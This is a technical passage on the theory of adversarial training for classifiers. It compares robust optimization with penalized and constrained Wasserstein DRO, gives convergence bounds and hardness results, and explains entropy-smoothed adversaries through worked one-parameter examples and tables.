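$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^*(\theta))$$

This is the simplest case of Danskin's theorem, the result to which Mądry and colleagues appeal for RO.

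For a bound on how fast this gradient changes, Sinha and colleagues use three more constants. L_θθ limits how fast the parameter gradient of the loss changes as the parameters change, L_θz how fast it changes as the input changes, and L_zθ how fast the input gradient changes as the parameters change. Take two models θ₁ and θ₂ with worst inputs z₁ and z₂. Under θ₁ the adversary's objective has zero slope at z₁, so under θ₂ its slope there is at most L_zθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. But strong concavity forces the slope at z₁ to be at least (γ − L) times the distance from z₁ to the maximum z₂. Hence

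$$\|z_1-z_2\|\le\frac{L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

The worst perturbation moves continuously as the model changes and cannot jump. The surrogate's gradient changes at a rate of at most L_θθ because of the parameters, plus L_θz times the rate at which the perturbation moves. The sum is the smoothness constant:

$$L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L}$$

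### The algorithm and its convergence bound

Each training step of the algorithm does three things:

1. It draws a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, it runs gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) until the result ẑ is within η of the maximum.
3. It takes a gradient step in θ on the loss at ẑ.

This is nearly the loop of PGD training, with a penalty in place of the projection. The convergence theorem concerns the expected surrogate F(θ). Let Δ be the gap between F at the start and its lowest value, σ² a bound on the variance of the single-example gradients, and T the number of training steps, each of size √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)). Then, for runs long enough that this step is small compared with 1/L_φ,

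$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\eta$$

The first term falls as 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function. The second term is the error from solving the inner problem inexactly, and it does not shrink with T. By strong concavity, if the inner objective at ẑ is within η of its maximum, then ẑ lies within √(2η/(γ − L)) of z\*, so the learner's gradient is off by at most L_θz times that distance. Squaring this bound gives the second term. Without strong concavity this step fails, since an input with almost the worst loss can lie far from the worst input and give a very different gradient.

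Both terms deteriorate as the price approaches the threshold. With L and all the other constants equal to 1:

| γ − L | Smoothness constant L_φ | Training steps needed, relative to the first row | Inner-error term | Inner error in z that may remain after 15 ascent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2η | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5.5 | 20η | 24% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50.5 | 200η | 86% |

Against a stronger adversary, the learner thus needs smaller steps and more of them. A given inner error also weakens the guarantee more, and the learner has to run the ascent for longer to keep that error small.

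Of the kinds of stability that matter here, the theorem secures two: the training procedure can solve the inner problem, and the gradients of the outer problem become small on average. It does not promise a good minimum. A point with a small gradient may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Nor does the theorem make penalized DRO more stable than ERM. The corresponding bound for ERM has L_θθ where this one has L_φ, and L_φ is never smaller. (If the loss is convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues obtain convergence at the rate 1/√T by a different route.)

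The assumptions are also stronger than they look, because a single value of L must hold for every parameter setting the algorithm might visit. Even a linear model with squared loss violates this, since its loss has curvature 2‖θ‖² in the input, which grows without limit as the weights grow. A fixed γ can therefore satisfy the condition only while the weights stay small enough.

### RO: a hard search and a worst-case loss with kinks

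The RO adversary maximizes the loss itself inside a box, with no penalty that the learner could raise to add curvature. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the exact worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. No known algorithm can always find it in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof relies on a construction by Katz and colleagues, who turn 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into questions about whether a perturbation can push a ReLU network's output past a given level. An algorithm that always found the worst perturbation could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

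This result concerns the hardest networks one can construct. It does not imply that attacks on trained image classifiers usually fail, let alone that RO training diverges. It is also hard to compare fairly with the convergence theorem, because the hardness result is for ReLU networks and the theorem is for smooth ones, so they differ in both the network and the adversary. The RO adversary's problem would still be nonconcave with smooth units, and penalized DRO loses its guarantee if the network uses ReLUs.

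Even if the RO adversary finds an exact worst perturbation, several perturbations may tie for worst, and the worst-case loss can then have a kink. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) points out that this can happen even when the original loss has no kinks. The gradient at one of the tied perturbations is then only a subgradient, one of a range of slopes at the kink. For losses convex in the parameters, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the form of Danskin's theorem that covers ties, in which the subgradients are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied perturbations.

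A step against a single subgradient can raise the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as a flaw in standard adversarial training, which uses one adversarial example at a time. The problem can arise with just two parameters, a and b. Let the loss be a + 3bδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is a + 3|b|. At a = 1 and b = 0, every δ gives a loss of 1. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 3), and a step of size 0.1 leads to a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, where the worst-case loss is 1.8. Averaging the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (1, 0) instead, and the same step lowers the worst-case loss to 0.9. The remedy in the literature is similarly to collect several adversarial examples and find the best combination of their gradients.

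An attack that misses the worst perturbation can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one ReLU, squared loss and a single data point at 0 with label 0. Suppose θ = 1 and the input can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst input is 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient in θ is 2. At any negative input, the output, the loss and the loss's gradients in the input and in θ are all zero. A gradient-based attack that starts at a negative input therefore stays there, and training on that input leaves θ unchanged.

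RO's objective is smooth under much the same conditions as DRO's. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin et al., 2022) proves that if the loss is locally strongly concave in the input, RO's worst-case loss is smooth, with a constant of the same form as L_φ. But nothing in RO makes the loss strongly concave. For instance, the squared loss of a linear model is convex in the input.

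### One example with three adversaries

Suppose a model predicts θx and is trained with squared loss on one example, which has input 1 and label 1. ERM minimizes (θ − 1)². If the adversary moves the input by d, the loss becomes (θ − 1 + θd)².

Under RO with ε = 0.5, the worst-case loss is

$$\left(|\theta-1|+0.5\,|\theta|\right)^2$$

For θ between 0 and 1 the adversary lowers the input by 0.5, and for θ above 1 it raises the input by 0.5. At θ = 1, where the function has its minimum, the two moves tie. The gradients at the tied moves are −0.5 and 1.5, and the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from one to the other. Gradient descent with steps of 0.1 ends up in a cycle of 0.86, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.03, then back to 0.86, without ever settling. (There is another kink at θ = 0, from the term |θ|. In linear regression under maximum-norm attacks, Xiao and colleagues find kinks wherever any single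 weight is zero.)

Now let the adversary pay γ = 4 per unit of squared distance. It maximizes (θ − 1 + θd)² − 4d², which is strongly concave in d as long as |θ| is below 2. The best move is d = θ(θ − 1)/(4 − θ²), and the robust surrogate is

$$\frac{4(\theta-1)^2}{4-\theta^2}$$

This function has no kink for |θ| < 2. Near the minimum, each gradient step with step size 0.1 brings θ about 27% closer to 1. The general condition gives the same range. The loss has curvature L = 2θ² in the input, so the threshold for plain squared distance is L/2 = θ², which a price of 4 exceeds exactly when |θ| < 2. When |θ| ≥ 2, the surrogate is infinite because the adversary always gains by moving the input farther.

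Constrained DRO with the matching budget, ρ = 0.25, minimizes ργ plus the surrogate over the price as well. For a general price above θ², the expression is

$$0.25\,\gamma+\frac{\gamma\,(\theta-1)^2}{\gamma-\theta^2}$$

Away from θ = 0 and θ = 1, the dual objective is minimized at γ = θ² + 2|θ||θ − 1|. Substituting this γ gives (|θ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)², which is the RO function, including its kink. At θ = 1, the minimizing γ equals the threshold, θ² = 1.

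| | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RO: move | −0.5 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RO and constrained DRO: worst-case loss | 0.303 | 0.25 | 0.423 |
| Penalized DRO, γ = 4: move | −0.028 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Penalized DRO, γ = 4: surrogate | 0.013 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Constrained DRO: best price minus threshold | 0.18 | 0 | 0.22 |

The last row shows where the kink comes from. As θ approaches 1, the best price for the constrained adversary falls to the threshold, the strong concavity disappears, and the bound on how fast the worst perturbation can move goes to infinity. Fixing the price at 4 keeps it above the threshold. The smoothness in this example therefore comes from fixing the price, not from letting the adversary choose a distribution.

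Adding regularization or smoothing to the original problem can also make the objective smooth, without fixing the price. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) regularizes constrained Wasserstein DRO and proves that the resulting objective is jointly smooth in the model parameters and the price, both of which the learner optimizes. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) smooths constrained DRO with nonconvex losses and searches for the price within a bounded range.

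The example also shows a weakness of penalized DRO. At θ = 1 its adversary leaves the input unchanged, although moving it by 0.5 would raise the loss from 0 to 0.25. A move of size d raises the loss by d² but incurs a penalty of 4d², so the penalty always exceeds the gain. The kink is gone because the adversary's attack shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1.

### Does a price high enough for the proof leave any adversary?

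Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues make this a general objection, arguing that a γ large enough to guarantee strong concavity keeps the perturbations so close to the training data that the objective degenerates toward ERM. The condition that makes the problem tractable therefore removes the robustness. They add that the γ the proof requires is hard to determine. Even the constant that limits how fast a network's output changes is NP-hard to compute, and loose upper bounds on it reach the order of 10⁶ for AlexNet, an early image classifier. L limits how fast the gradient changes and is in general at least as hard to bound.

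How close the surrogate comes to the ordinary loss follows from the definition of L. Let g now be the input gradient of the loss at the training example z₀. The loss differs from its linear approximation at z₀ by at most L/2 times the squared distance moved. Subtracting the penalty and maximizing gives, for γ > L,

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2(\gamma+L)}\;\le\;\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)-\ell(\theta;z_0)\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|^2}{2(\gamma-L)}$$

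So in the range the proof covers, penalized DRO behaves roughly like ERM with an added penalty on the squared input gradient. The penalty vanishes as γ grows, so the objection holds in that limit. Whether the penalty is negligible at a value of γ the proof allows depends on L. For γ = 2L and a gradient of norm 1, the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by between 0.17 and 0.5 if L = 1. If L = 10⁶, the excess is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and training is effectively ERM.

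The inequality also explains why the adversary is idle at θ = 1. If g is zero, the surrogate equals the ordinary loss for every γ above L. An example that the model fits perfectly, at a narrow minimum of the loss, therefore adds nothing to the penalized objective, whereas the RO adversary would move it to a point where the loss is higher. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient is never exactly zero, but it is tiny for examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently.

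Sinha and colleagues aimed to guarantee only "small to moderate" amounts of robustness, and they write that for small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others. They also checked whether the inner problem was strongly concave for a convolutional network with exponential linear units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With γ set to 0.04 times the average norm of an image, or about 0.37, it was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. After halving γ, it was not strongly concave for over 10% of them.

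At a price of 0.37, the adversary can still alter MNIST images. Moving an image by a tenth of the average norm costs about 0.31, so the adversary will do so if it raises the loss by more than that. The 98% figure is therefore evidence that, for a small smooth network on an easy task, the condition can nearly hold while the attack remains real. It does not verify the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem requires the curvature bound at every input and for every model along the training path, and the 98% describes the trained network. The check that Sinha and colleagues propose, computing second derivatives at each training example, is also approximate by their own account.

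The figure of 10⁶ is also limited as evidence, because it is a loose upper bound on a first-order constant, and the true curvature near the data may be far smaller. It shows that one cannot choose γ from theory for a large network, which is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that every γ satisfying the condition would make the adversary ineffective. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' claim that practitioners who want a powerful adversary choose γ far below L is better supported. Those practitioners cannot cite the convergence theorem in support of their training runs.

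Below the threshold, gradient ascent can fail with no visible sign. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a loss with two elongated peaks, of heights 200 and 500, and set the price at 3 per unit of squared distance, far below the threshold of about 500 implied by the loss's curvature. After 8,000 ascent steps, the input at (−1, 1) has moved to (2.17, 1.98) and the input at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), each a local maximum. If the two inputs swapped endpoints, the average loss would stay the same and the average squared distance would fall by about 4.3, so the adversary's average objective would rise by about 13. Running the ascent for longer would not find this better attack, because the ascent has already converged.

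They therefore propose letting each example in a training batch move to the best point that any search in the batch has found. They prove that this comes arbitrarily close to the true worst case at any positive price, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows, provided the data distribution has positive density everywhere. This removes the threshold in principle, but the batch might have to be enormous in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image.

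### Convergence results for RO

Without strong concavity, some convergence theory survives. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a bound for penalized DRO at any price when the loss is convex in θ. Let F be the exact worst-case objective, θ\* its minimizer, G a bound on the parameter gradient and e_t the amount by which the adversary falls short of its maximum at step t. After H steps of suitable constant size, the average θ̄ of the parameters satisfies

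$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{G\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\sqrt H}+\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}e_t$$

The argument adapts a standard result for minimax problems and does not require a price. A gradient taken at a nearly worst perturbation gives a line that lies below the worst-case loss everywhere and is only e_t below it at the current parameters. The same holds for an adversary confined to a box, so RO also converges up to the average error of the attack for convex losses, including non-smooth ones. The losses of deep networks are not convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect similar behaviour near local minima but do not prove it.

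For nonconvex losses, *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the adversary find the worst perturbation. The learner minimizes the loss under the attack the adversary actually runs, such as K steps of gradient ascent. If the attack's output changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so does the loss after the attack. The adversary may also run several attacks and keep the most damaging result, but this can reintroduce kinks in the loss where two attacks are equally damaging.

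When a function has kinks, its gradient can stay large even very close to a minimum. For example, |θ| has slope 1 at θ = 0.001, although its minimum is at θ = 0. Fiez and colleagues therefore measure convergence by the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a version of the function without kinks. The envelope's value at a point is the minimum, over all points, of the original function's value plus a penalty for the distance from the starting point. Where the envelope's gradient is small, the learner is close to a point where the original function has a small subgradient.

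By this measure, stochastic gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/a⁴ to reduce the gradient norm to a. The theorem of Sinha and colleagues implies the same exponent, since their bound on the average squared gradient norm after T steps falls as 1/√T. The fixed penalty therefore does not improve the convergence rate of penalized DRO. Its advantages are in the constants and in the objective to which the result applies.

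The constants depend on how far a change in the parameters can shift the attack's output. Let s be the attack's step size, and let L here bound the rate of change of all the gradients of the adversary's objective. Fiez and colleagues show that, for a nonconcave inner problem, K steps of ascent can shift the output by up to (1 + sL)ᴷ times the change in the parameters. For a concave problem the factor is at most sLK, and for a strongly concave one it is at most L divided by the strong-concavity constant, whatever K is. With sL = 1 and ten attack steps, the nonconcave bound is 1,024 and the concave bound is 10. Penalized DRO is in the strongly concave case when its penalty coefficient is above the threshold, so its adversary can run a longer attack without making the learner's problem less smooth. Fiez and colleagues expect exponential growth to be rare in practice, and in their MNIST test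 the gradient norms did not grow exponentially with the attack's length.

Their theorem does not cover standard RO training. Projecting back into the box is not a smooth operation, so the theorem does not apply to PGD, and their own adversarial training experiment uses unprojected gradient ascent. The theorem also requires a loss with well-behaved first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. The learner must also follow the total gradient, which includes the effect of its parameters on the attack, whereas standard training treats the perturbed image as fixed. Even when all the conditions hold, the learner converges only with respect to the attack it trained against.

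One special case of the theorem separates RO's two difficulties, the kinks in its objective and the search for the worst perturbation. An attack that returns the same perturbation whatever the parameters are is smooth in the parameters. If the adversary can only choose the worst from a finite list of such perturbations, the theorem covers RO exactly, including ties, with no exponential constant. Kinks alone therefore do not stop RO from converging, but they do force the learner to take small steps. In the one-parameter example, steps of 0.01 keep θ within 0.02 of the minimum. The search is the harder obstacle. A list that allowed each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image to go up, go down or stay the same would have 3³⁰⁷² entries, and the learner would need the worst of them at every step. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax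 problems* (2026) identifies the same bottleneck, a global maximization inside every evaluation of the objective, and describes the fully nonconvex and nonconcave case as less explored than cases with structure on one side.

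## Proofs for an adversary that spreads its attack over many perturbations

A fixed penalty on perturbations makes the adversary's search easy only if the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss. A second line of theory removes this condition by letting the adversary spread each example's weight over many perturbed inputs. This works because the expected loss is linear in the adversary's distribution, even when the loss is an irregular function of the input.

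### Linear in the distribution, whatever the loss

If the adversary mixes two distributions Q₁ and Q₂ in proportions t and 1 − t, the expected losses mix in the same proportions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{tQ_1+(1-t)Q_2}[\ell] = t\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[\ell]+(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}[\ell]$$

The expected loss is therefore linear in Q. The Wasserstein ball is also convex, since a mixture of two distributions that respect the budget respects it too. Every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is global, because gradually shifting weight towards a more damaging distribution raises the expected loss from the start. Moving a single perturbed image from one local maximum of the loss to a higher one, however, may require passing through images with lower loss.

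Against a fixed model, spreading gains the RO adversary nothing, because an average over the box cannot exceed the maximum. It matters once the learner responds. Take again the model that predicts θx and has one training example, with input 1, label 1 and squared loss, and let the adversary move the input by up to 0.5. If the adversary commits to input 0.5, the learner answers with θ = 2 and has no loss. The learner can answer any other single move equally well. But if the adversary puts weight ¾ on input 0.5 and ¼ on input 1.5, the expected loss is

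$$\tfrac34(0.5\,\theta-1)^2+\tfrac14(1.5\,\theta-1)^2=0.75\,(\theta-1)^2+0.25$$

The learner's best answer is θ = 1, with a loss of 0.25, and at θ = 1 no permitted move raises the loss above 0.25. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Such a pair is a saddle point, or in game theory a Nash equilibrium. (The average squared move is 0.25, so the same pair is also a saddle point for constrained DRO with ρ = 0.25.)

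In this example, RO training cycles around θ = 1 because it trains on only one of the two tied moves at a time. When the adversary mixes the two moves with weights ¾ and ¼, the loss is quadratic in θ, and each gradient step with step size 0.1 brings θ 15% closer to 1.

### When a saddle point exists, and who can find it

*New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) proves that constrained DRO has a saddle point under two main conditions and some technical ones. The main conditions are that the set of permitted parameters is convex and that the loss is convex in θ for every fixed input. The loss need not be concave in the input, and the moving cost need not be convex. One technical condition is that the loss grows more slowly than the moving cost as inputs move far away. A continuous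 loss satisfies this condition if the inputs have a bounded range, as pixel values do.

At a saddle point (θ\*, Q\*), the robust parameters θ\* minimize the expected loss under a single distribution Q\*, which statisticians call the least favourable distribution. A learner who knew Q\* could train on it as in ERM, without an adversary.

Q\* differs from the attack that adversarial training normally computes, which is a best response to the current model. In the example, always moving the input to 0.5 is a best response to θ = 1, since it achieves the full loss of 0.25, but it is not an equilibrium strategy, because the learner can reduce the loss by changing θ. Shafiee and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack in an image classification task. The images from the best response could deceive only the algorithm, while those from the equilibrium distribution could also deceive a person.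 This fits the definition of an equilibrium distribution, which has to be hard for every permitted model and so cannot rely on the weaknesses of any single one.

The theorem establishes that Q\* exists but gives no way to compute it. Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, call the linearity appealing but point out that the problem now has infinitely many dimensions. Even if the adversary had to choose from the finite list of 3³⁰⁷² perturbed versions of a small image, a distribution would need a weight for each of them. For the RO adversary, one solution of this linear problem puts all the weight on the worst image, so solving it exactly means finding that image. A program can instead store a few perturbed images and move them by gradient ascent, but the expected loss is not concave in their positions, so the ascent can again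 get stuck at local maxima.

Equilibria are harder still to find because, once the learner has responded, the adversary's objective is the minimum of infinitely many linear functions of Q, which is concave but no longer linear. Shafiee and colleagues reduce the search for an equilibrium to a finite convex program when the data set is finite, the moving cost is convex in the perturbed input, and the loss is the maximum of finitely many pieces, each convex in θ and concave in the input. This reduction therefore assumes a form of the concavity that the existence proof did not need.

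For deep networks, a saddle point may not even exist, because the loss is not convex in θ. The learner could also randomize by choosing a mixture of networks, which would make the expected loss linear in each player's distribution. Piat and colleagues mention work that trains such mixtures, but standard training produces a single network.

Linearity also leaves the kinks in the learner's objective. RO's worst-case loss is the same function of θ whether or not the adversary can mix perturbations. It still has a kink at θ = 1 because many mixtures of the two moves tie for worst there. To break such ties, the adversary's objective has to be strictly concave in the distribution.

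### A penalty on concentrating the attack

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, supply this curvature with a divergence penalty. They start from ∞-Wasserstein DRO, which coincides with RO, so each example's weight stays within distance ε of where it began. As a reference they take the plan that scatters each example uniformly over its ball. The adversary may choose another plan, but pays η times its φ-divergence from the reference. Both plans give each example the same total weight, so the penalty separates into one term per example. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the loss for example z₀ becomes

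$$\psi_\eta(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{Q\ \text{on}\ B_\varepsilon(z_0)}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,U)\right\}$$

where U is the uniform distribution on the ball B_ε(z₀).

This problem has an exact solution. Let Q\* be the distribution whose density relative to U is exp(ℓ/η), divided by its average over the ball so that the total weight is 1. Taking the logarithm of this density and substituting for ℓ gives, for every Q with a density on the ball,

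$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,U)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_U\left[e^{\ell/\eta}\right]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only at Q = Q\*. So Q\* is the unique worst distribution, and

$$\psi_\eta(\theta;z_0)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim U}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\theta;Z)}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

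An average over the ball has replaced the maximum. Wang and colleagues prove a dual for φ-divergences in general, in which each example needs a minimization over one extra number μ:

$$\psi_\eta(\theta;z_0)=\inf_{\mu}\left\{\mu+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim U}\left[(\eta\varphi)^*\big(\ell(\theta;Z)-\mu\big)\right]\right\}$$

The star denotes the convex conjugate, (ηφ)\*(s) = sup over t of {st − ηφ(t)}. The loss must be measurable, but it may have kinks and any number of local maxima in the input. If the penalty only caps the adversary's density at 1/α times the uniform density, the formula gives the average loss over the worst fraction α of the ball.

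Under the KL penalty, the worst distribution covers the whole ball instead of a single worst point, with more weight where the loss is higher. If half the ball has loss 1 and the other half has loss 0, then at η = 1 the adversary puts 73% of the weight on the half with loss 1, and the smoothed loss is 0.62. At η = 0.1 it puts 99.995% there, and the smoothed loss is 0.93. As η falls to zero, the smoothed loss approaches the RO value of 1. Wang and colleagues prove this convergence to the RO value in general.

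Differentiating ψ_η gives the average of the ordinary parameter gradients, weighted by the worst density:

$$\nabla_\theta\psi_\eta(\theta;z_0)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q^*}\left[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

A small change in θ changes the weights only slightly, whereas in RO it can move the worst point across the ball. Differentiating once more adds a term equal to 1/η times the variance of the parameter gradients under Q\*. If those gradients have norm at most G and are L_θθ-Lipschitz in θ, the gradient of ψ_η is Lipschitz with constant at most L_θθ + G²/η. This bound does not depend on the curvature of the loss in the input, so the loss |z|, for which every fixed penalty on perturbations fails, causes no difficulty here.

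In the one-example problem, for simplicity, let the reference put half its weight on each of the inputs 0.5 and 1.5, and set η = 0.1. The smoothed loss has its minimum at θ ≈ 0.953, where the adversary's weights are 0.71 and 0.29, close to the equilibrium weights of ¾ and ¼. Gradient steps of 0.1, which cycled under RO, now settle at this minimum, but the resulting model has an RO loss of 0.274, compared with the best possible 0.25.

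### Estimating the average by sampling

The learner cannot compute the average over a ball in thousands of dimensions exactly, so it samples. At each training step, it draws an example, picks m random points from that example's ball, weights each point in proportion to exp(ℓ/η), and updates the model using the weighted average of the gradients at those points.

The estimate is biased downward, because the logarithm of a sample average is, in expectation, lower than the logarithm of the true average. In the half-and-half example at η = 0.1, the true value is 0.93, but the estimate averages 0.50 with one point, 0.72 with two and 0.92 with eight. With a single point, the weights have no effect, and the method reduces to training on randomly perturbed inputs for any η.

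Using more points reduces the bias but takes more computation, so Wang and colleagues use multilevel Monte Carlo. For each draw, the learner picks a random level k, with high levels rare, and samples 2ᵏ points. It computes how much the estimate changes when it uses all the points instead of half, and scales up this correction to make up for the level's rarity. On average, the corrections add up to the estimate from the highest level. In their image experiments, the highest level was 7, or 128 points. If each level is half as likely as the one below, the average draw uses only about four points.

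For losses convex in θ, Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to get within a tolerance a of the minimum grows as a⁻². For nonconvex losses with the KL penalty, the number needed to reduce the gradient norm to a grows as a⁻⁴. Both rates hold up to logarithmic factors, and Wang and colleagues describe them as near-optimal. Spreading the attack widens the class of losses for which a proof exists, but it does not speed up convergence in the sense of improving the nonconvex exponent, which is the same in the theorems for penalized DRO and for smooth attacks.

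If the loss lies between 0 and B, the constants in the nonconvex proof grow like e^(2B/η) to e^(4B/η) as η shrinks. For B = 1, these factors range from about 7 to 55 at η = 1, and from about 5 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 0.1. The constants are upper bounds, and training may go far better than they suggest. The exact objective's smoothness constant grows only as 1/η. The exponential growth comes from sampling, because a small η gives almost all the weight to a few rare points, which a small sample will usually miss.

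### Attacks that occupy little of the ball

An adversary who searches for the worst point doesn't care how large the harmful region is. A smoothed loss depends on its volume. If a share p of the ball has loss 1 and the rest has loss 0, then

$$\psi_\eta=\eta\log\left(1+p\left(e^{1/\eta}-1\right)\right)$$

For p = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.1, this is about 0.002, although the worst-case loss is 1. The penalty for putting more than the uniform share of weight on the harmful millionth of perturbations is so large that the adversary puts only about 2% of the weight there. The attack begins to have a noticeable effect when η falls well below 1/log(1/p), which here is 0.072.

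Small volumes are normal in high dimensions. For example, a region half as wide as the box in each of 3,072 directions occupies 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the box's volume, so η would have to be well below 0.0005.

An attack can also be rare without occupying a small isolated pocket. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the altered panda as the result of many tiny shifts that add up because they all push in the harmful direction. Suppose the loss is linear in the input over the box, each of 3,072 colour values contributes equally, and shifting all of them the harmful way raises the loss by 1. A random point in the box shifts some values the harmful way and others the opposite way, so the effects largely cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.01. The table gives the smoothed loss in all three cases, each with an RO value of 1.

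| η | Half the ball has loss 1 | A millionth of the ball has loss 1 | 3,072 small effects that can add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Another result of Wang and colleagues explains the last column. As ε and η shrink together, the smoothed objective approaches a form of regularized ERM that depends on the ratio ε/η. If ε/η grows without limit, the regularization term is ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient, the same as for RO to first order. If ε/η goes to zero, the term is proportional to ε²/η times the variance of the loss's linear change over random directions in the ball. For a box and the KL penalty, this equals ε²‖g‖²/(6η), where g is the input gradient of the loss and ‖g‖ is its Euclidean length. Penalized DRO with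 a large penalty coefficient also reduces to a penalty on the squared input gradient, so with enough smoothing the two methods train against nearly the same weak adversary.

Wang and colleagues do not directly address rare attacks. They recommend the method for attacks that leave the data with a continuous distribution, such as added white noise, which excludes an adversary who searches for one precise pattern. Their image experiments used η = 0.9. How much this setting understates the harm from rare attacks depends on the scale of the loss, because the exponential depends only on the ratio ℓ/η. Multiplying the loss by ten at η = 1 gives the η = 0.1 row with every entry multiplied by ten. A confidently wrong classifier can have a cross-entropy loss of 10 or more, so the first two rows may be too pessimistic for real networks. Sampling also limits the method, whatever the value of η. In the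 linear example, the most harmful of 128 random points raises the loss by less than 0.03 on average.

Piat and colleagues use the same uniform reference and exponential average, but gradually shrink η during training and draw more samples as they do so. They prove convergence to critical points of the RO objective without assuming that the loss is convex in θ or concave in the input, though they assume a bounded data space and a loss whose parameter gradient varies smoothly with θ. This guarantee is stronger than convergence at a fixed η because it applies to the RO objective itself. But it holds only in the limit, and sampling a region that fills a millionth of the ball takes about a million points per example.

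### Other ways to spread the attack

Sinkhorn DRO, an earlier method from the same group as Wang and colleagues, adds an entropy penalty to ordinary Wasserstein DRO, where the transport cost is finite and there is no fixed radius around each example. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) describes the adversary as being penalized for deviating from a baseline transport plan. The dual again replaces the search over inputs with an exponential average, but the reference distribution is no longer uniform on a ball. In one version that Piat and colleagues discuss, its density falls off exponentially with the transport cost, which for squared distance gives a Gaussian around each example. The learner also has to choose or optimize the penalty weight γ, which the fixed-radius version doesn't have. Unlike in penalized DRO, γ need not exceed the curvature of the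 loss. The volume of a harmful region still matters, since a region that the reference distribution rarely samples adds little to the average unless the smoothing is very weak. Wang and colleagues note that the Sinkhorn result does not cover their own case, ∞-Wasserstein DRO, because it corresponds to an infinite transport cost outside the ball.

Birrell and Ebrahimi propose to put the divergence elsewhere. Their adversary first reweights the training examples, paying a divergence, and then moves them, paying a transport cost. With KL and a price γ on both, the worst case is

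$$\gamma\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\left(\frac{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)}{\gamma}\right)\right)$$

which gives vulnerable examples more influence on training. They argue that reweighting and moving examples suits adversarial training better than penalizing the transport plan. But the exponential average here runs over examples. Each robust surrogate φ_γ still contains a maximization over inputs, so this method leaves the hard search where it was.

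*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives each example its own distribution of perturbations inside the maximum-norm box. The adversary maximizes the expected loss plus λ times the distribution's entropy. Without the entropy term, the best distribution concentrates on a single point and the method becomes RO. Entropy on a box equals minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, plus a constant, so for λ = η this is the same ideal problem as Wang and colleagues' with KL and a box. In practice, the two methods differ in how the adversary searches for the distribution. In their basic version, Dong and colleagues draw a normal random number for each pixel, apply the tanh function and multiply by ε. They then adjust the means and standard deviations by gradient ascent, so the distribution can move towards harmful regions that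 uniform sampling would almost never hit.

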